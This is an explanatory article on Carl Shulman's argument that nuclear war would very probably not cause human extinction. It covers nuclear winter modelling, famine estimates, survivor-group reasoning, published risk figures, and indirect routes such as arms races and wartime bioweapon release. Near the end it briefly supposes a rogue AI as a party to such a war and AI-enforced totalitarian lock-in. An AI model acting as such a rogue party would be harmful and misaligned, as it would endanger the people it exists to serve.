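# Carl Shulman on nuclear war, nuclear winter and human extinction

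## The question Shulman asked and how nuclear winter works

Carl Shulman is a Canadian-American researcher who studies catastrophic risks and advanced artificial intelligence. Since at least 2012 he has argued that a nuclear war could kill billions of people but would very probably not kill everyone. Most of the worry about extinction comes from nuclear winter, the global cooling and dimming that would follow if burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere. His argument therefore involves climate science that researchers still dispute.

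Shulman has a philosophy degree from Harvard, attended law school at New York University and has worked for a hedge fund and a law firm, according to *Carl Shulman*, a profile on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good). He was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, and directed careers research at the advice charity 80,000 Hours. He was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2012 to 2024, according to AI Prophecy Index's *Carl Shulman*. He has advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, which in 2018 paid for a $5 million fund that he administers at his discretion.

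Shulman's views on nuclear war are scattered across interviews and forum comments. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, which runs to 2019, lists no paper by him on the subject, but it does list a blog interview with the climate scientist Luke Oman, dated 5 November 2012. In September 2013 Shulman talked to the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose staff wrote up his points as *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013). He discussed the subject again in a November 2020 forum comment, *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020), and in a long 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2021, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021). He later commented under the forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*.

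### The last one per cent

Shulman opened the 2012 interview with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse, because the past may be only a tiny fraction of human history and extinction would cut off the rest.

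Shulman remarked that philosophers had argued at length about the ethics of this, but almost nobody had written about the factual question of how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone. Parfit's two wars differ greatly, because the one that kills 99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. A year later, Shulman told GiveWell that many estimates of catastrophic risks still left out the chance that the catastrophe would cause extinction. Martin Hellman, for instance, had estimated how likely a nuclear war is without discussing its effects.

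The same notes define "global catastrophe" and "existential risk". A global catastrophe, strictly defined, is a disaster that kills a large part of humanity or disrupts industrial civilization, though people use "global catastrophic risk" more loosely, sometimes even for financial crises. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will end, or that the future potential of the civilization that descends from it will be drastically and permanently damaged. A war that killed half the world would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors died out or never recovered.

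If humanity would recover from a disaster, one can measure the harm in lives and economic damage and compare preventing it with, say, buying bednets against malaria. The value of preventing an existential catastrophe depends much more on how one values future generations.

Shulman also separates two kinds of existential risk from nuclear war. Direct extinction risk is the chance that the war itself kills everyone, through blast, radiation or famine. Indirect risk is the chance that the war contributes to a later or accompanying disaster that causes extinction or permanent loss, for example because a government at war releases its biological weapons. In 2020 Shulman thought it very unlikely that current arsenals could cause extinction directly. In his comment under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, he added that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect.

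Nuclear winter is a direct risk. Shulman called it the most obvious path from nuclear war to extinction. This makes sense because radioactive contamination is mainly a problem near the explosions, while soot in the upper atmosphere spreads over the whole planet, including countries that took no part in the war.

### From warheads to famine

The process starts with the heat of a warhead's flash, which can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave then wrecks buildings and starts more fires, though it can also blow some out. If a city holds enough fuel and the weather is favourable, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a single large fire with a powerful column of rising air. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, describes what happens next.

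Burning buildings, vehicles and roads give off soot, and how long it stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the layer where weather happens, rain and settling remove particles within days or weeks. In the stratosphere above it, air mixes very little vertically, so particles can stay for years. Because soot is dark, it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can lift it higher. The pale sulphate particles from volcanoes hardly do this.

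Less sunlight then reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and oceans more slowly. A colder surface evaporates less water, so rainfall drops too, and the summer monsoons fail because they need land that is warmer than the sea. Crops get less light, less water and a shorter season between frosts, often too short for them to ripen. People live on stored food and starve when it runs out.

In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) simulated how soot from a nuclear war would affect the weather. This was the first nuclear winter study to use a model with a full ocean and to run it for ten years. In the severe case, they put 150 teragrams (Tg), or 150 million tonnes, of smoke into the upper troposphere over the United States and Russia during one week in May.

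The Earth's average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8°C and stayed that low for years. After a decade it was still about 4°C down. The depth of the last ice age was about 5°C colder than the present. Global rainfall fell by about 45%. Summers cooled by more than 20°C over large parts of North America and by more than 30°C over much of Eurasia. In Ukraine, the daily minimum temperature stayed below freezing for more than two years. These effects lasted because the soot stayed in the atmosphere. Its mass took 4.6 years to fall to about 37% of the starting amount, compared with one year for the particles from a typical volcanic eruption.

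Robock and colleagues took the 150 Tg figure from the middle of an earlier range, 20 to 290 Tg, rather than calculating it. They estimated that it matched the use of every nuclear weapon then in existence, and named the amount of smoke as their greatest uncertainty. The duration of the cooling depends less on that amount. When they simulated only 50 Tg, the cooling was roughly half as deep but lasted about as long, because that smoke also rose into the upper stratosphere.

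In 2022 Robock's group at Rutgers University, working with crop and fishery modellers elsewhere, carried the calculation through to food. They looked at six amounts of soot. These are three of them:

| Soot | War assumed | Killed directly | Without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 Tg | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
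| 150 Tg | United States, its allies, Russia and China, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the 150 Tg case, the calories from the world's main crops fall by around 90% three to four years after the war. The famine figures are for a world in which all international trade in food stops, people eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and whoever controls the remaining food shares it out to keep as many people alive as possible. The trade assumption raises the estimated toll, while the sharing assumption lowers it. The baseline is the 2010 population of the countries studied, 6.7 billion.

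In the 2007 estimate, it took the entire world arsenal, about 5,000 megatons, to produce 150 Tg of soot. The 2022 estimate reached the same amount with 4,400 weapons totaling 440 megatons, less than a tenth as much, all of it on urban targets. The soot figure therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the targets and how they burn, and the scientific dispute is about these assumptions.

### The dispute over soot

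Researchers largely agree that a great mass of soot in the stratosphere would chill the planet. They disagree about whether that much soot would get there, as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. University scientists, led by the Rutgers group, expect severe cooling. Scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the US laboratories that design nuclear weapons, have questioned that prediction.

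However, the forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* describes a difference between the two laboratories. The Los Alamos modellers found that firestorms are very unlikely to form even where fuel is dense, so hardly any soot rises far. The Livermore modellers did not estimate how likely a firestorm is, but they found that if one forms, there is a significant chance that it carries soot high into the atmosphere. This puts them closer to Rutgers than to Los Alamos on that step. Most of the gap between the estimates therefore depends on whether a modern city under nuclear attack would burn as a firestorm.

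Both laboratories modelled only fission weapons, like the Hiroshima bomb. The Los Alamos paper is about a regional war, so it is weak evidence about a war between the United States and Russia, in which much larger thermonuclear weapons would fall on many more cities. The Rutgers group published a critical comment on the paper in 2019, which Robock lists on his group's web page, *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*.

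Real fires provide only limited evidence. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and it rose further, as the Rutgers models predict. This is good evidence that soot lifts itself, but those fires sent up at most 0.02 Tg of soot, and the severe scenario needs 7,500 times as much. Robock and colleagues wrote that smoke from city fires reached the upper atmosphere in San Francisco in 1906 and Dresden in 1945, citing an eyewitness report by Jack London and Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five*. The National Academies committee warned that old urban fires may be a poor guide because building materials, city layouts and fire standards have changed.

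Each side has accused the other of political motives since the 1980s, though such motives are not evidence about how cities burn. In that decade the astronomer Carl Sagan used nuclear winter to argue against first-strike strategies, and the weapons physicist Edward Teller called him a propagandizer. Ross mostly criticises the laboratories, which have an institutional stake in nuclear weapons and, he says, do not collaborate with the university scientists. The Rutgers group promotes the treaty to ban nuclear weapons on its web page, and its funders include Open Philanthropy, the organisation Shulman advises. In 2021 Shulman noted that Sagan's activism had given some people, particularly in the military establishment, a reason to doubt the modelling choices behind the projections.

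In the 2025 review, the committee declined to settle the matter. It did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided saying which existing studies deserve more trust. It found relatively large uncertainty at the fire stage (what would burn, whether fires would merge, how much soot they would give off) and at the last stage, where the outcome depends on how people react. It also called the amount of soot that rain would wash out a major unknown. Its main recommendation was organised comparisons in which different teams run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

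Some of the National Academies committee's advice points towards less soot than 150 Tg. Earlier analysts sometimes assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the committee thought it more likely to fire about half. The largest reference war in the committee's report uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number behind the estimate of 5.3 billion people without food. The committee also wants scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and other targets. At the report's launch, panel members urged researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. But the committee did not give a soot figure or death toll for any of its wars, so its report does not provide a milder forecast.

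The question was still open in 2026. The newest paper on Robock's list, from that year, makes the group's existing model output available to others. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

Shulman's conclusion about extinction does not depend on the milder models being right. If Los Alamos is right about large wars as well as small ones, nuclear winter barely happens, and the most obvious way for a nuclear war to cause extinction is mostly ruled out. If Rutgers is right, more than five billion people may starve, but subtracting them and the direct deaths from the study's 6.7 billion people leaves about a billion who still have food at the end of the second year. That would be appalling, but far short of Parfit's 100%. In 2012, Oman gave Shulman an estimate of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for the chance of extinction, assuming the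 full 150 Tg. Shulman has called the extreme versions of nuclear winter "plausibly exaggerated", in the comment under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, but his view of direct extinction risk depends little on that.

Shulman's harder problem is what happens to the remaining billion people after the second year. He told GiveWell in 2013 that the effects of a nuclear winter would become less deadly over time and allow recovery. In the 2007 simulation, this takes more than ten years.

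## Why Shulman expects some people to survive

### Blast and radiation

Shulman's argument is mostly about famine because the weapons themselves could not reach everyone. In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a forum post that Shulman commented on in 2020, Jeffrey Ladish calculated an upper limit on the area that the blasts could cover. A one-megaton warhead knocks down most houses over about 155 square kilometres. Ladish assumed that everyone in that area dies and that all of the world's roughly 14,000 warheads are this powerful, though he thought the true average was probably closer to a tenth of that. Together the blasts would cover 2.17 million square kilometres, compared with his figure of 10.2 million for the world's urban land.

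Ladish's figure for urban area is too high because it is 2% of the planet's entire surface, 510 million square kilometres including oceans. Two per cent of the land is only about 3 million square kilometres, and Vasco Grilo uses 1.9 million in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*. So if every warhead really had a yield of one megaton, the world's arsenals could in principle cover most or all of its cities.

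They could not do so with realistic yields. The area a blast wrecks grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead wrecks about 33 square kilometres, and 14,000 of them would wreck about 470,000 square kilometres, a quarter of Grilo's urban area. Grilo also cites a 2023 estimate that a Russian first strike could destroy at most 65,300 square kilometres, which is smaller than Portugal. Billions of people also live outside cities, and many live in countries that no nuclear power has a reason to attack.

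Fallout spreads further. By Ladish's figures, a one-megaton explosion at ground level would expose about 8,000 square kilometres to more than 100 rads an hour, and a dose of 400 rads kills about half of those who receive it. For 14,000 such explosions, the total would be 112 million square kilometres, or three quarters of the Earth's land. But war planners mostly keep ground bursts for hardened targets. Against cities they prefer explosions in the air, which flatten a larger area and leave little fallout. Wind also spreads fallout unevenly, and even in the worst places the radiation drops to survivable levels within weeks, so people in simple shelters could outlast it.

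Ladish put the chance that a full-scale war causes extinction at under 1%, and attributed nearly all of that risk to climate effects. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), James Scouras also rejects as careless the label "existential" for nuclear war, though he stresses that its likelihood and consequences are both highly uncertain.

### Food without harvests

Six months before he interviewed Oman, Shulman roughly tallied what people could eat if farming stopped for a year. In his blog post *What to eat during impact winter?* (2012), he started with grain. The world produced about 2.3 billion tonnes of cereals a year and held about 22% of that in stock, enough for 80 days. People ate only 46% of the cereals directly. Animals ate 34%, and the rest went to biofuel, seed, industry and spoilage. If people slaughtered their livestock and stopped making biofuel, the stocks might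 last close to half a year.

The slaughtered animals might provide about as much food as the grain stocks. Fishing fleets could catch as much as possible before the fish died from lack of light. Households and suppliers were wasting 30 to 50% of food, so cutting waste could stretch supplies by 40 to 100%. Shulman also listed smaller or less certain sources, such as fungi and termites living on dead forests, greenhouses lit by wind or geothermal power, and microbes that turn fossil fuels into food.

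He concluded that all this could plausibly keep most of the world's population alive for a year without agriculture, and a smaller population for much longer. A reader pointed out that a nuclear winter could stop farming for several years. That would raise the death toll a great deal but the risk of extinction much less, because food that would keep 3.5 billion people alive for one year would keep 350 million alive for ten, if they could preserve it.

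Shulman's inventory assumes that people gather the food efficiently and share it to save as many lives as possible, but he doubted that they would. A war would kill essential workers, cut transport and destroy some of the stocks, and he expected social conflict to make things worse. However, unequal sharing makes extinction less likely. Grilo notes that in the 2022 famine study's 150 Tg case, equal shares would come to about 1,080 kilocalories per person per day, less than the 1,140 or so that a resting body uses. Everyone would eventually starve on that amount, whereas unequal sharing would let some people survive because they took more by force or lived near the food.

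### Oman's estimate

Oman helped run the 2007 simulation, so he knew the severe scenario well. In *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012), Shulman asked him how likely that scenario was to leave nobody alive. Oman estimated the probability at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, assuming the war had already happened.

Oman started from the closest natural comparison he knew, the Toba supervolcano eruption in Sumatra some 70,000 years ago. He thought it might have changed the climate about as much as a nuclear winter would, and for about as long. When Shulman asked about his reasoning, Oman agreed that many eruptions of this size must have happened over tens of millions of years without wiping out humanity's ancestors, so the risk from each must be low, and lower still for people with modern technology.

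He then focused on the Southern Hemisphere, because humanity would go extinct only if people there died out too. In the 2007 scenario, the smoke rises over the United States and Russia, so less of it reaches the south. Toba is near the equator and presumably spread its particles more evenly. Oman expected the worst effects in the interiors of the northern continents and milder ones in places like New Zealand. Survivors would live mainly on fish and whatever they could grow with little or no fertilizer or fuel. He put the minimum viable population, the smallest number of people from which humanity could be expected to recover, between 1,000 and 5,000.

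The record of past survivals can't by itself support an estimate as low as 1 in 10,000. Toba was the largest eruption of the past two million years, according to The Conversation's *When an ancient volcanic supereruption caused sudden cooling early humans got lucky*. If eruptions that large come once in two million years, human ancestors survived perhaps 15 of them in 30 million years. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude standard rule, would then put the chance of dying out in the next one at 1 in 17. The record is also biased, because if an eruption had killed off the ancestral line, nobody would be here to count it. The lower estimate therefore depends on other reasons, mainly that humans now number in the billions, live on every continent and have better tools.

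A probability this low can easily be much smaller than the chance that the model behind it is wrong, so Shulman asked Oman how likely nuclear winter was to be materially worse than Toba. Oman said 20 to 30% for the Northern Hemisphere and perhaps 1 to 5% for the Southern Hemisphere.

Assume that extinction would have a 1% chance if the south fared materially worse than expected. This possibility alone would add between 1 in 10,000 (1% of 1%) and 1 in 2,000 (1% of 5%) to the total risk, which would match or exceed the top of Oman's range. The range can therefore hold only if extinction remains very unlikely even when the south does worse than expected. If the chance of the south doing worse is 5%, the chance of extinction then could be no more than 0.2%.

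Oman had never made such an estimate before and said he could be "off base". Two colleagues he consulted gave no figures but replied "very close to 0" and "very low probability". Their answers lend his estimate some support, but all three are climate scientists, and much of the question is about how people would cope.

### What later research says about Toba

Oman said his estimate of Toba's climate effect was one of his biggest uncertainties. Newer papers had suggested a smaller effect than he had assumed. He said that if a mild cooling had nearly wiped out humanity, the risk from nuclear winter would probably be significantly higher.

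The story that Toba nearly drove humans extinct comes partly from genetics. The DNA of people alive today suggests that the human population once fell sharply, perhaps to fewer than 10,000. But researchers still dispute whether Toba caused this bottleneck, as EarthSky explains.

Later climate work does suggest that Toba was milder than Oman assumed, at least in many places. Researchers ran 42 simulations, varying the amount of volcanic emissions and the season, and Inside Science reported likely cooling of 4 to 10°C in Europe, North America and central Asia. Other regions avoided the worst of the cooling. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers took part, said this would explain why archaeologists see only modest effects on early humans in Africa. A team led by Gopesh Jha reported signs of regional warming, not freezing, at a site in India, according to the Max Planck Institute of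 Geoanthropology's *New Study Challenges ‘Volcanic Winter’ Theory After Ancient Toba Eruption* (2025).

Archaeologists have also found sites where people were doing well at the time. Popular Science's *Humans flourished through a supervolcano eruption 74,000 years ago* describes one in South Africa, but adds that the find does not settle the debate. IFLScience's *74000 years ago was a terrible time to be a human* reports that people also lived in the Horn of Africa around the time of the eruption, where a 2024 study matched volcanic glass in the ground to Toba.

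These findings both support and weaken Oman's argument. If Toba did not cause the bottleneck, humanity did not come close to dying out around 70,000 BC, and the main reason for alarm goes away. But if Toba was mild, surviving it is poor evidence that people could survive something much worse. In the 2007 simulation, the whole planet cools by an average of 7 to 8°C, which is within the range the Toba simulations give for the hardest-hit regions alone, and soot stays in the atmosphere several times longer than volcanic particles. Toba is therefore weaker evidence about nuclear winter than Oman supposed, and the case that some people would survive has to rest more on who would be alive today and where.

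The 2022 study's supplementary data provides better evidence for his view of the south. Grilo found there that Australia's production of major crops and sea fish is 24% higher than normal in the second year of the 150 Tg case, so the country would be far from having nothing to eat that year. This is only one country in one year, and world crop production falls furthest in the third and fourth years. Refugees could also overwhelm the places that still have food.

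### From a few survivors to none

Oman told Shulman that he did not have a good sense of how much harder it is to kill 100% of people than 99%. Luisa Rodriguez later studied this question for the Forethought Foundation, asking whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction within about a generation, for several initial death tolls. She thought extinction very unlikely after a catastrophe that killed 90% of people and caused a nuclear winter. She still thought it fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 survivors. She guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Parfit's 99% war would leave 80 million people, and that population would have to shrink by a factor of at least 1,000 to reach this range.

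Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all 800 would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

The weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges, is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A nuclear winter would hit all the groups at once, and a second shared disaster, such as an epidemic, could do the same. The result also depends heavily on group size. If the same 8 million people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45%. But it is very pessimistic to assume that a group of 100,000 has a 99% chance of leaving practically no survivors.

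People with enough land and tools could still die for lack of skill. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, more than 100 well-equipped men who died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. City dwellers might do no better. But she estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and leftover supplies would give others some time to learn. A small population could also recover. She puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000, lower than Oman's estimate, and notes that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive now descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

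None of this research models a 150 Tg winter with refugees, epidemics and fighting over food. Still, it supports Shulman's expectation better than Toba does, because it deals directly with how the last survivors could die.

### Putting a number on it

In a later reply under Ladish's post, Shulman gave his own estimate. Another commenter had asked how likely nuclear weapons were to cause human extinction by the end of 2100. Shulman answered that the chance of their doing so "alone and directly" was "enough below 0.1%" that he judges work on nuclear risk mainly by the deaths and disruption it prevents. He probably wrote the reply in 2022 or later, since the next comment in the exchange cites a 2022 paper.

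This figure includes the chance that no large war happens, whereas Oman's assumes one. If a war producing 150 Tg had a 20% chance of happening by 2100 (again only an assumption), Oman's estimate would imply an extinction risk of between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500,000. Shulman can be right even if Oman was much too optimistic. On the same assumption, such a war could have an almost 0.5% chance of causing extinction, nearly fifty times the top of Oman's range, and the total risk would still be under 0.1%.

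Other estimates vary greatly, partly because they measure different things. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated the risk of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Grilo calculated an annual figure.

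| Source | What the figure measures | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | Extinction, given 150 Tg of soot | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Shulman | Direct extinction by 2100 | Below 1 in 1,000, by an unstated margin |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe over a century | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Tournament superforecasters (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074%, or about 1 in 1,350 |
| Tournament nuclear experts (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55%, or about 1 in 180 |
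| Grilo | Extinction in a given year, 2025–2050 | 5.93 in a trillion |

In a comment under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, Shulman called Ord's estimates too high. Ord's figure also covers permanent loss of humanity's potential without extinction, so they disagree about extinction by less than the difference between their figures. The nuclear experts are further from Shulman, with a median more than five times his upper limit. Only 13 of them took part, compared with 88 superforecasters, and nobody has a track record in predicting extinction. Several participants argued that even the worst war would leave more than 5,000 people alive on islands or in remote regions.

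Grilo's number is so low because he multiplied three small probabilities: a 1.31% annual chance of a nuclear attack, a 4.22% chance that the attack leaves the world with too little food, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage causes extinction. The product is 5.53 in ten billion. He then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of this and an even lower figure, 6.36 in a hundred trillion, which came from the death tolls of past wars.

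The one-in-a-million step is the least convincing. Grilo based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. One commenter objected that this is the risk in an ordinary year, not in a year of global famine. Grilo replied that humans are much safer than other mammals in ordinary years and that a food shortage would raise their risk to that of a typical species, but a typical species is not living through a nuclear winter. Replacing this step with Oman's highest figure, 1 in 10,000, and leaving out the past wars gives a risk of about 1 in 240,000 over 75 years. Grilo's other numbers imply about a 5.5% chance of a global food shortage over a century, so about one such shortage in 55 would have to end in extinction to reach Ord's 1 in 1,000.

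Another commenter objected to the whole method, arguing that to trust a figure like 5.93 in a trillion, one should be able to make about 170 billion independent predictions of this kind and expect only one to be wrong. Grilo thought this argument would also wrongly reject other astronomically low probabilities, such as the chance that a person grows to ten metres tall, which is tiny even though the human body is complicated. He said that uncertainty does not necessarily mean higher risk, and that he had already allowed for unknown dangers in the one-in-a-million step. For the superforecasters to be right, he said, his model would have to be missing 99.9998% of the risk.

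The commenter did not find that surprising. Scientists have measured billions of people, but nobody has observed a war between countries with large nuclear arsenals. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a standard model of mortgage securities would have put the probability of their mass default at something like 1 in 10^200, but they defaulted anyway. When a model gives such a small probability, almost all the real risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

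The commenter's argument is stronger. If there is a 1% chance that Grilo's model is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is one in a million a year, that possibility alone adds 1 in 100 million a year, about 1,700 times his whole estimate. But this adds up to less than one in a million over 75 years, so allowing for such an error still leaves the risk far below Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000. Anyone defending that figure has to explain how a war would kill the last groups of survivors, and soot and hunger alone do not seem to be enough.

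## How nuclear war could still contribute to extinction or permanent loss

Nuclear war could contribute to extinction or permanent loss through more than soot and hunger. In his forum comments, Shulman describes a future with far larger arsenals, a war in which governments also release biological weapons, and political damage that outlasts the war. He gives no probability for any of these.

### Larger arsenals

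When Shulman wrote that nuclear war was very unlikely to cause extinction directly, he meant a war with current arsenals. In the same comment, dated 7 November 2020, he pointed out that the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War, compared with 14,000 when he was writing. Economies have grown so much since the Cold War peak that a new arms race could go much further.

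Shulman based his estimate of how many warheads countries could build on military budgets. The United States was spending a little over $700 billion a year on its military, about a thirtieth of its national output. In the 1950s and 1960s it spent about a tenth, and the same share today would be $2.1 trillion. Shulman cited prices of about $20 million for a warhead and $50–100 million, all-in, for an intercontinental missile. If half of the $2.1 trillion went on nuclear weapons, that $1.05 trillion would buy 21,000 missiles a year at $50 million each. He concluded that the United States and China could each build more than 20,000, put several warheads on each, and reach "millions of warheads over a decade or so".

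The table assumes five warheads per missile and a constant budget, but the extra warheads cost money too, so the prices don't quite support that total.

| Cost of each missile with its warheads | Missiles a year | Warheads after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, with the warheads free | 21,000 | 1,050,000 |
| $50 million plus five warheads at $20 million | 7,000 | 350,000 |
| $100 million plus five warheads at $20 million | 5,250 | 262,500 |

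One country could build a million warheads in ten years only if each warhead and its share of a missile cost about $10.5 million, instead of the $30–40 million these prices imply. Shulman argued that costs might fall that far through mass production, better technology and cheaper ways to deliver the warheads, among other reasons. He added that if AI and robotics greatly sped up economic growth, the numbers could rise by orders of magnitude. Ladish replied that many military systems get more expensive over time. The forecast of millions of warheads therefore assumes a richer or more automated economy. Even the smaller totals are alarming, since one country with 350,000 warheads would have five times as many as the whole world had at the Cold War peak.

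Larger arsenals would not cause proportionally more harm. In 2012 Shulman asked Oman about arsenals 100 times larger, suggesting that damage would level off because there are only so many cities to burn. Oman agreed, and thought that beyond a certain number of weapons, the amount of soot reaching the Southern Hemisphere would matter more. An arms race would therefore be most dangerous if it also brought tropical or southern countries into the war.

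Blast alone would miss most of the planet. If 350,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each were used, they would wreck about 11.6 million square kilometres, which is six times Grilo's figure for the world's urban area but only 8% of the world's land. Fallout is more worrying. If the contaminated area grows in proportion to yield, the same warheads exploding at ground level could spread radiation at the level Ladish considers dangerous over 280 million square kilometres, nearly twice the Earth's land area. Much of that area would overlap or be at sea, and people in shelters could outlast the radiation, but far fewer places would be safe without shelter.

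Shulman noted that countries could also design warheads to produce much more radiation. Ladish answered that this would reduce their explosive power and require a big change in strategy, which he gave about a 3% chance of happening over the next 70 years. But he accepted the broader point that the Cold War total was evidence that arsenals of that size could return, and he said he would make clear that his post was about present risks.

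So far, governments are not building on anything like this scale. The world had about 12,700 warheads in 2022. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 31 superforecasters gave a median forecast of 13,500 for 2040, only 6% more. They made that forecast before New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) explain in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the treaty had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and that its end left them without a limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. The two governments had reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor.

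Those six months passed without a new treaty. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia had offered to keep the main limits in place for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the Kremlin's spokesman complained in late September that talks should have started "yesterday". In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Blinova (2026) wrote for the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But their declaration does not limit how many weapons anyone builds,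 so the arms race Shulman described is now easier to start than it was in 2020.

### Other weapons in the same war

A government that has already fired its nuclear arsenal has less reason to hold back its other weapons. Shulman argued in 2020 that other weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons that cause pandemics, would be much more likely to be used in an all-out nuclear war than in peacetime. He also mentioned swarms of drones, which might kill survivors in bunkers. Future versions of all these weapons, used together, might cause extinction even if none could alone. His estimate of below 0.1% excludes this possibility.

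He repeated the argument in his later comment under Grilo's post. He wrote that if a country had a large secret biological weapons programme, the chance that it would release everything at once "skyrockets" in an all-out war, which would also disrupt defences against those weapons. Grilo asked whether there was any evidence for this, and Shulman did not address the question in his next reply.

The best evidence is the Soviet programme, which Shulman cited in 2020 and again in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. He wrote that the Soviet Union developed pandemic weapons for use in this kind of war, and did so in secret after joining the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. This shows that a major power may build such an arsenal and hide it, though not that Soviet leaders would have used all of it.

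Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used them against the other's troops or cities, even when Germany was losing. However, both feared retaliation, and that fear would do much less to deter a government whose cities had already been destroyed. Even a desperate government would still have a reason not to start a pandemic, because it would also spread to the government's own surviving population and to neutral countries. Shulman is probably right that deliberate release is much more likely in an all-out war than in peacetime, but any estimate of how likely it would be in such a war is a guess.

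If it did happen, it would weaken Rodriguez's argument about separate groups of survivors, because a disease could spread from one group to the next. Hungry people are also more vulnerable to infection, and few survivors would have hospitals or new vaccines. But the war would stop most of the flights and shipping that carry diseases between continents, so the most isolated groups might never be exposed. Drones could reach some of these groups, but somebody would have to keep hunting survivors after the war. Shulman also allows for a war in which a rogue AI is one of the parties.

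Even if each step is unlikely, the indirect risk could exceed the direct risk. Suppose a full-scale nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening by 2100, 5% of such wars lead to the release of a large biological arsenal, and 1% of those releases leave no survivors. The risk of extinction by this route would then be 1 in 10,000. That is five times the highest risk from nuclear winter implied by Oman's estimate, assuming the same chance of war. Nobody knows how likely such a release is or how likely it is to leave no survivors, but neither probability has to be high for Shulman to be right that most of the risk is indirect.

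### Political damage and lock-in

In a comment on Grilo's post of 25 February 2024, Shulman argued that most of the world's people could survive a nuclear war but that it could still change who governs them. He agreed with Grilo that people should not focus on nuclear war as a direct extinction risk. But he thought Grilo greatly underestimated how much worse the future would be after a war that devastated Russia, NATO and its allies.

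Such a war would disrupt international cooperation. Shulman also worried about "rerolling contingent nice aspects of modern liberal democracy". If today's democracies are partly the result of good luck, the political systems that emerged after the war would probably be worse.

Shulman's main example is a war in which Russia largely destroys the NATO economies and their semiconductor supply chains. China stays out and dominates the world just before the arrival of powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Shulman thought this would make a big difference to the chance of permanent totalitarianism, with one dictator's values overriding everyone else's. This would be a case of lock-in, a permanent or nearly permanent state of affairs. Past dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died or the army stopped obeying, but a regime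 with AI soldiers and officials might not have these weaknesses.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in a podcast interview that Grilo quotes. He thought it quite plausible that a nuclear war would affect the very long-term future most by influencing whether liberal democracies or a dictatorship develop AGI.

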